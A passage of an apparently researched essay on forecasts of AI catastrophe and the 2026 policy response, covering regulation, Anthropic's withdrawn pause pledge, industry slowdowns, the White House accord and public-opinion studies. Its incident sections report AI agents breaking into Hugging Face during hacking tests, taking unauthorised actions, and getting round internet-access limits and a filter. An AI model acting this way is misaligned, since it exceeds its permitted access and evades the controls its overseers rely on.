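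New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them.

The United States has no mandatory national framework for AI, as Scribner (2026) noted in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. Congress is considering several bills, including one that would permanently ban superintelligence. The White House has proposed a national policy that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

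### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments support, called Newsom's problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on weak evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may have no time left, especially if AI's abilities jump suddenly. The 2026 edition added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

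Critics object that the dilemma can justify either course, since an opponent of regulation can quote its first half and a supporter its second. An official choosing between the two courses has to estimate how likely good evidence is to arrive in time.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. If it is, it will do 100 units of harm, and a measure costing 5 units would prevent half of that. Acting now is worth

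0.2 × 50 − 5 = 5 units.

A government that waits will pay for the measure only if it gets proof. If the danger is real, let w be the chance that proof arrives while the measure can still work. Waiting is then worth

0.2 × w × (50 − 5) = 9w,

so it is the better choice if w is above 56%. If the danger has a 50% chance of being real, w has to be above 89%. Someone who expects a series of small accidents before any large one will put w high and can reasonably wait. Someone who expects AI to hide its intentions until it is too powerful to stop will put w close to zero.

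Governments can also raise w. Stephen Casper and colleagues' *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that tobacco companies delayed regulation by demanding more evidence, and argues that AI policy should first aim to produce that evidence. SB 53's incident reports provide some of it. In the example, a reporting law that cost almost nothing and raised w from 40% to 60% would make waiting the better choice. That may be one reason companies find such laws easier to accept than SB 1047.

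Another response to the dilemma is to decide in advance which evidence will trigger which measure. Anthropic was one of the first companies to do this, but in 2026 it withdrew the most demanding part of its promise.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of the leading American laboratories, signed a statement that governments should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. The statement didn't commit the signatories to anything. Later that year Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

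Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Gulf News, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. A forecast of catastrophe can therefore become a reason to keep building AI, because the more dangerous a company thinks the technology is, the less it may want to leave it to careless developers.

Whether this argument works depends on how the rivals behave. In the following example, pausing lets Anthropic make its own AI safer but lowers its chance of reaching superintelligence first.

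| What happens | Chance that Anthropic is first | Risk if Anthropic is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 50% | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Anthropic pauses and rivals hurry as before | 20% | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Anthropic pauses and rivals hurry less | 20% | 5% | 13% | 11.4% |

Anthropic's argument holds in the second row of the table and fails in the third. Doubling every risk leaves the order of the rows unchanged, so Anthropic couldn't decide whether to pause from a higher p(doom) alone. It needs to know how much its own progress makes other companies rush.

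Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that this effect exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the company's record supports the strategy overall. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence, and that this is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

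### What made companies stop

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Both companies stopped some of their work.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
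|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training, for several weeks | Claude had taken unauthorised actions |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

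Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier*, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that racing drivers have to obey the flag, while AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It led to weeks of lost training because people expected a more capable group of agents to do far more harm. So even a company that reacts to an event is usually relying on a forecast, though other people can examine the event it starts from.

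The US government also acted on what models could already do. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos later returned in a limited form with added safeguards, as Scribner reports. Gulf News says national security concerns recently delayed Anthropic and OpenAI models, and it calls the newest models' hacking abilities unprecedented. An executive order issued in June covers AI-enabled cyber defence and classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. A voluntary scheme gives officials up to 30 days of early access to new models. The administration opposed most regulation, but it intervened quickly when the danger was a cyberattack, which it could understand without a theory of superintelligence.

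### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI and accused his former employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but kept going because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), publicly agreed about the danger but stayed at the company to work on it. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

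Days later, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI, he wrote, had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he argued could have been a catastrophe if a more capable group of agents had ignored instructions in the same way. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither reason was a probability of extinction.

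Unlike Hubinger's forecast, this one can be checked by September 2027. It assumes that developers won't fix the agents' behaviour before the agents become more capable. OpenAI tightened its controls in August, and the Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. That is a single failure, much milder than July's, but it suggests that the first round of fixes was incomplete.

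Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

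He also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the extra time would have been nearly useless, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Researchers can now learn from current models what can go wrong, so he thinks a year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's models, late pauses work better for much the same reason. The argument applies to laboratory research, but laws and treaties take years to negotiate, and governments could have started on those in 2023. Amodei himself complains about slow institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares them to Tolkien's Treebeard.

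Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk supported Amodei but expected companies to continue research at the same speed and withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### Trump's refusal and the accord

President Trump rejected the idea within days. In a post that GZERO Media quotes, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and blamed proposals for regulation on conspiracy theorists and traitors. He thought AI needed only a strong and smart president.

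Amodei's figures support a better argument for refusing. He wants to gain a year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown that long would erase the lead unless China also slowed or fell further behind. An official can therefore accept Hubinger's 10% and still oppose a slowdown that covers only democracies. Vance also worried about such a slowdown after reading *AI 2027*.

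Amodei wants to lengthen the lead through export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the output of American ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could work, but they make the third step harder. China's *Global Times* called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and keep China out of AI governance, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The US and Chinese governments did agree later in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

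David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise Trump on AI, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to suspend competition law so that they could form a cartel, with evaluators to police their competitors. He said they were free to slow down if they thought their models were dangerous, and that they faced huge legal claims if a model enabled a major cyberattack (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *AIpocalypse Now*). The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat works less well as the possible harm grows, and not at all for extinction. Sacks's advice to slow down alone also doesn't address the problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge.

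On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. The monitoring must ensure that models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways", which OpenAI's agents had done in July.

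The accord resembles Amodei's first step but leaves out the other two, and it sets no limit on the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement is voluntary, appoints no common auditor and specifies no method of testing. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation.

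Some people who dismiss the extinction forecasts still want governments to do more. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" but urged governments to regulate AI. GZERO Media expects AI to cause crises without ending civilisation, and proposes an independent international body modelled on a central bank.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it continued.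 Among the pauses in 2026, this is the clearest case of a company acting on a forecast.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

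Amodei also wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to give a regulator the power to block a dangerous release. Another rule would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research. If a company produced a new model every six months and made no progress on the next during the wait, a 60-day rule would lengthen each cycle by a third and a 14-day rule by 8%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model.

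OpenAI responded the same day by proposing a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than cause humanity to lose control of its future, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report.

In his November essay, Amodei says the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", but thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

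In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If the risk starts at 10%, safety work would have to remove about two-thirds of the remaining risk each year to reach 1% in two years. Removing only a tenth each year would take about 22 years. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China the offer was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

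### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before the second essay, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest listing in history. OpenAI was also preparing to list. Critics had been linking the companies' warnings to their financial interests since September, when GZERO Media argued that companies spending cash faster than they earn it benefit from making their products seem all-powerful, and that slower development helps them when they are short of money and data centres.

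Slower development could make Anthropic more profitable if the company can cut its spending on computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went to serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian business report. Most of the rest went on training, research and free users. Anthropic would save much less if it had already signed contracts for the computing power.

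Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sharper objection that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, since outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training starts. Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business. After the company's stock market listing, Amodei presented the same delay as safety leadership. Meanwhile, the company released new models in September and November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

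Defenders can reply that the warnings long predate the listings. Hundreds of people signed the 2023 statement, many of them academics with nothing to sell. Ferguson concedes that Anthropic's staff have talked this way for years, but says such talk used to help them raise money, so a long record of warnings doesn't prove that they are disinterested. Sacrifices are better evidence, and NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei says this probably lost the company a significant part of its lead.

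Ferguson's main answer is that the incidents are the real reason for slowing down. This is the best reply to the charge, because the companies didn't control that evidence. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, and METR then investigated it independently. A company's motives matter much less when the victim of an attack has published the facts first than when the company announces a delay that outsiders can't observe.

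Whether a slowdown would entrench the biggest companies depends more on the rules than on anyone's sincerity. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fears that a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as others are trying to catch up. If only the leaders slowed down, their rivals would gain on them. The leaders would benefit if the limits also stopped smaller companies from reaching the frontier, or if audits cost so much that only large companies could afford them. SB 53 avoids some of this problem by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

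Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If it lets them see its training schedule and publish their findings, they could tell outsiders in January whether Anthropic was really holding the training run until the safety work was done.

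## How do different audiences respond when they hear such forecasts?

People who publish forecasts of AI catastrophe usually hope that somebody will act on them. A listener may come to believe in the risk, worry about it, support a policy against it, or act herself, for example by signing a petition or changing her vote, but one response doesn't always lead to the next. Most studies measure only one or two of these responses, so a finding about worry doesn't show how people will vote.

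### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

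The 89 people who completed both surveys put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 50.5% on average beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that is a single step on the surveys' scale of seven ranges. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers' answers changed the most.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
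|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people.

Kestin and Soares had no control group. Random changes of mind would produce about as many rises as falls, so chance is a poor explanation for 29 rises and 6 falls. But after an hour of discussion about extinction, people may feel they ought to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. About 180 people attended, and half of them are missing from the comparison. Those who left early may have been the least impressed.

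The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the event, 96% agreed. The study is decent evidence that a talk can raise the estimates of interested newcomers for at least an hour. The study didn't measure which policies attendees wanted or whether the change lasted.

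### Being told a date

Campaigners often assume that people will demand action once they learn how little time is left. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this idea in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in professions ranging from software engineering to nursing by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group got no date.

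Giving an earlier date in the forecast generally made no difference to people's worry about job losses or to their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and found that they worried somewhat more about unemployment than the control group did, but wanted the same policies.

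UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that when the forecasts were considered separately, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 easier to believe than claims of imminent disruption. The result could also be luck, since three comparisons that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm have about a 14% chance of producing at least one if they are independent.

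The study's main weakness is that it didn't test how far people trusted the forecasts. Someone who ignores a date because she doesn't believe it might react strongly to one she does believe. The experiment could also have missed modest effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the experiment would often fail to detect a true difference of less than about eight percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question.

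All the outcomes concerned work, so the study provides limited evidence about how people respond to forecasts of catastrophe. A basic income is expensive and divides political parties, whereas most voters wouldn't notice any burden from a law that makes AI companies test their models. A forecast's date might therefore affect support for such a law even if it doesn't affect support for a basic income. Workers can also try to protect themselves by retraining, but nobody can protect themselves from extinction that way. Even so, anyone who expects a near date alone to win support for AI safety laws is relying on an effect that Menon and Zhang looked for in a related case and didn't find.

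### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object that attention is limited and that forecasts of human extinction will draw it away from biased algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics add that the distraction suits AI companies, which would rather discuss a speculative danger than answer for harms they are already causing.

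When executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Lennard (2026) repeated the charge in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She pointed out that their warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She doesn't think it matters whether the executives are sincere, because talk of extinction is convenient for them either way.

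In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim with three experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

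The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, and its last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large, corrected for the number of tests.

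| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 1% |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 22% |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 56% |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 37% |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 71% |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 5.1% |
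| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 67% |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The one decrease is the largest change on the ten-point scale and narrowly misses significance at the 5% level, so it was worth testing again. Hoes and Gilardi did so in the third experiment, with a larger American sample, and the decrease did not recur. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

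*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes's more careful wording fits the evidence better. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments refute the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care much less about bias or job losses, at least straight afterwards. But participants could rate every danger highly, while an editor with one front page or a legislative committee with time for three hearings has to choose among them.

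Governments' actions in 2023 are mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order came five months after AI scientists and executives signed their statement on extinction, and it covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as safety. At the British government's AI summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Nobody knows what either would have covered without the warnings. Lennard's claim about executives' motives is even harder to test, and a survey of newspaper readers can't test it.

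Opinion polls support Hoes and Gilardi's result about the public. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of September, after weeks of news about extinction. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

### Which messages make people want to act?

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI, but the main article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying action in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which aimed to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions asking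 which of four randomly chosen messages was the most compelling and which the least.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Four people from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the study. They want to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation and accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, though they did have a campaign strategy to support.

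The study's method ranks the themes, so one must finish last even if all six are persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. A better message about extinction might have raised that theme's score too. The study also didn't require participants to sign or send anything.

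Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The message test did not examine these explanations. The film *The Day After* (1983) showed Americans a nuclear war and did affect public opinion, which counts against the idea that people avoid messages about mass death. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many could remember the Second World War.

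Even the winning theme, jobs, may not produce much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Menon and Zhang's study, the forecasts likewise increased participants' worry but not their demand for policies. A campaign about jobs might also win support for the wrong measure. Voters who fear unemployment may ask for limits on automation, which would do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

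### What people mean by a percentage

None of these studies tested whether people who hear "1%" want different policies from people who hear "20%". Surveys suggest that many people don't use such numbers as forecasters do. In a 2019 report by GovAI, a research centre, the American public's average estimates of the likelihood of 15 global risks all lie between 45% and 69%. The average was 45% for harm from AI, 49% for weapons of mass destruction and 69% for natural disasters, even though natural disasters happen every year. One likely reason is that some people say "50%" when they have no idea, which pulls every average towards the middle.

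The format of the question matters too, as the "1 in X" experiment by the 2022 tournament's organisers showed.

Describing risk in words is no more precise than using numbers. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) summarised this as about two-thirds of respondents warning of "moderate risk". That summary groups people who are nearly certain AI will destroy humanity with people who may think it quite unlikely.

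A forecast can reassure people who had expected worse. Hinton's 10% is alarming to someone who had never thought about extinction, but good news to the 17% who thought it almost certain. If an official announced that experts put the risk at 5%, average concern could fall.

People's expectations about dates are just as unsettled. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the American public's median forecast was that AGI would arrive in two years. In the spring of 2026, the public's median date for AI that succeeds at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The public's two answers are inconsistent, since an AGI should be able to do a day's programming. The samples differed, but many people seem to invent a date when surveyed.

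### Local officials

Elected officials are a small but important audience because they write the rules. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

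ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a series of public warnings all came out between the two surveys. Hatz and colleagues did not show officials a forecast and measure the response, so they can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of seeing what the new chatbots could do. The harms that most officials expected were familiar ones, including surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%). Local officials also have little power over the companies that build frontier models, and 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years.

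Democratic and Republican officials expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed about what to do. Democrats were more likely to favour safety rules, stronger antitrust law and a larger safety net. Only 30% of officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not, so many would have to rely on someone else's judgment of which measures work.

Influential people may also weigh the risks differently from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation about 56% of the time, and those that put innovation first 44%. The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky. It was weaker among people with high incomes, university education and professional or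 managerial jobs, the kind of people who tend to advise governments. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the regulations at random but not people's fears, so they can't show that making someone more afraid would change their choice. They asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not extinction.

### From worry to votes

By September 2026, 69% of 1,277 American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The share who wanted action depended on the options the pollster offered.

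| Measure | Support | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Slowing AI development "would be a good thing" | 55% | The Straits Times |
| Pausing AI development to reduce the risks | 48% | The Blaze |
| Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Stopping AI completely | "Very few" | CBS News |

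The questions differ, and the 30% would probably be higher if Quinnipiac had not offered slowing down as an alternative, which 47% chose. But support clearly shrinks as the measure becomes more drastic. CBS News attributes the reluctance to stop partly to hopes for medical discoveries and partly to a belief that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Vance raised the same worry about China after reading *AI 2027*. In the 2024 study of attitudes to sentient AI, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, perhaps because it is easier to support banning a machine that nobody has used yet.

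Worry has also begun to divide people by politics. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups had lived through the same incidents and could read the same forecasts. They may be taking their views from politicians they trust, as Hatz and colleagues note that voters tend to do on polarised issues. Trump had rejected a slowdown, while Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. If so, conservatives may pay more attention to who delivers a warning than to the probability in it.

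In exit polls for the November midterm elections, American voters picked their most important issue from a list. The economy came first, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). A voter who is frightened of AI may still care more about the price of groceries. Even if AI worries her most, she can't express that with her vote unless the candidates disagree about it.

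## How can a warning be judged after people have acted on it?

People who act on a forecast make it harder to check, because they change the event it was about. This effect, called reflexivity, can make a forecast come true or keep it from coming true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast, in which depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. A warning is self-defeating if, for example, engineers say that a dam will burst, the town pays for repairs, and the dam holds, which makes the engineers look like alarmists.

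### Four possible outcomes

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People acted | The measures were too weak or too late, or they did the damage | The measures worked, or there was never much danger |
| Nobody acted | The warning was probably right | The warning was wrong, or people were lucky |

Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, catastrophe has an 80% chance of following within a decade when nobody acts and a 10% chance when people do. If it is unsound, no catastrophe happens either way. After a decade without a catastrophe in which nobody acted, an observer's confidence in the warning should fall from 50% to 17%. If people did act, it should fall only to 47%.

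The second result depends on the measures having worked. If they cut the chance of catastrophe only from 80% to 70%, confidence in the warning should fall to 23%. Anyone who defends a warning by pointing out that people acted on it therefore needs evidence of how much the measures reduced the risk. Otherwise, the same defence would work for every false alarm that led to spending.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* leaves out the top row of the table. It calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. Its examples include a 1964 claim that the world had entered an age of famine and a 2019 prediction that tens of millions would quickly die in the next pandemic, which it contrasts with the 7 million Covid killed in three years. But farmers planted new, more productive kinds of wheat and rice after 1964, and governments vaccinated billions of people against Covid.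 The 7 million figure also includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021, so the pandemic warning was not far off even though people acted.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list of predicted catastrophes that never happened, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. Such lists have another weakness when the subject is human extinction, because nobody would be left to add a correct forecast.

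### What Report 9 projected

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published by a team at Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, projected deaths from Covid. The team's model simulates individual people who meet others at home, school and work and in the wider community. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. With no restraint on its spread, the virus would infect 81% of the population and kill about 0.9% of those infected. In a population of 65 million, those percentages give about 474,000 deaths, and the full simulation gave 510,000.

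| What people in Great Britain do | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| Take no measures and don't change their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolate cases, quarantine households and distance the over-70s for a few months | About 250,000 |
| Isolate cases, quarantine households and distance everyone for most of two years | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities also closed | 8,700 to 39,000 |

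For the United States, the first projection was 2.2 million deaths and the second 1.1 to 1.2 million.

More intervention did not always save more lives in the model. The few months of milder measures in the second row cut deaths by half, but by only about 30% when school closures were added. With schools closed, fewer people would catch the virus while the measures lasted, so fewer would be immune when they ended, and a second wave would follow.

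Ferguson and colleagues called the first row unlikely and expected people to become more careful even without orders. They concluded that suppression, the strictest approach, was "the only viable strategy at the current time", but wrote that they had not considered its economic or ethical implications. Their projections alone could not justify that conclusion, for the same reason that a p(doom) alone can't justify a treaty. The British government published the work the same day with a note that it had not been peer-reviewed, and ordered a lockdown a week later.

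### Was Report 9 wrong?

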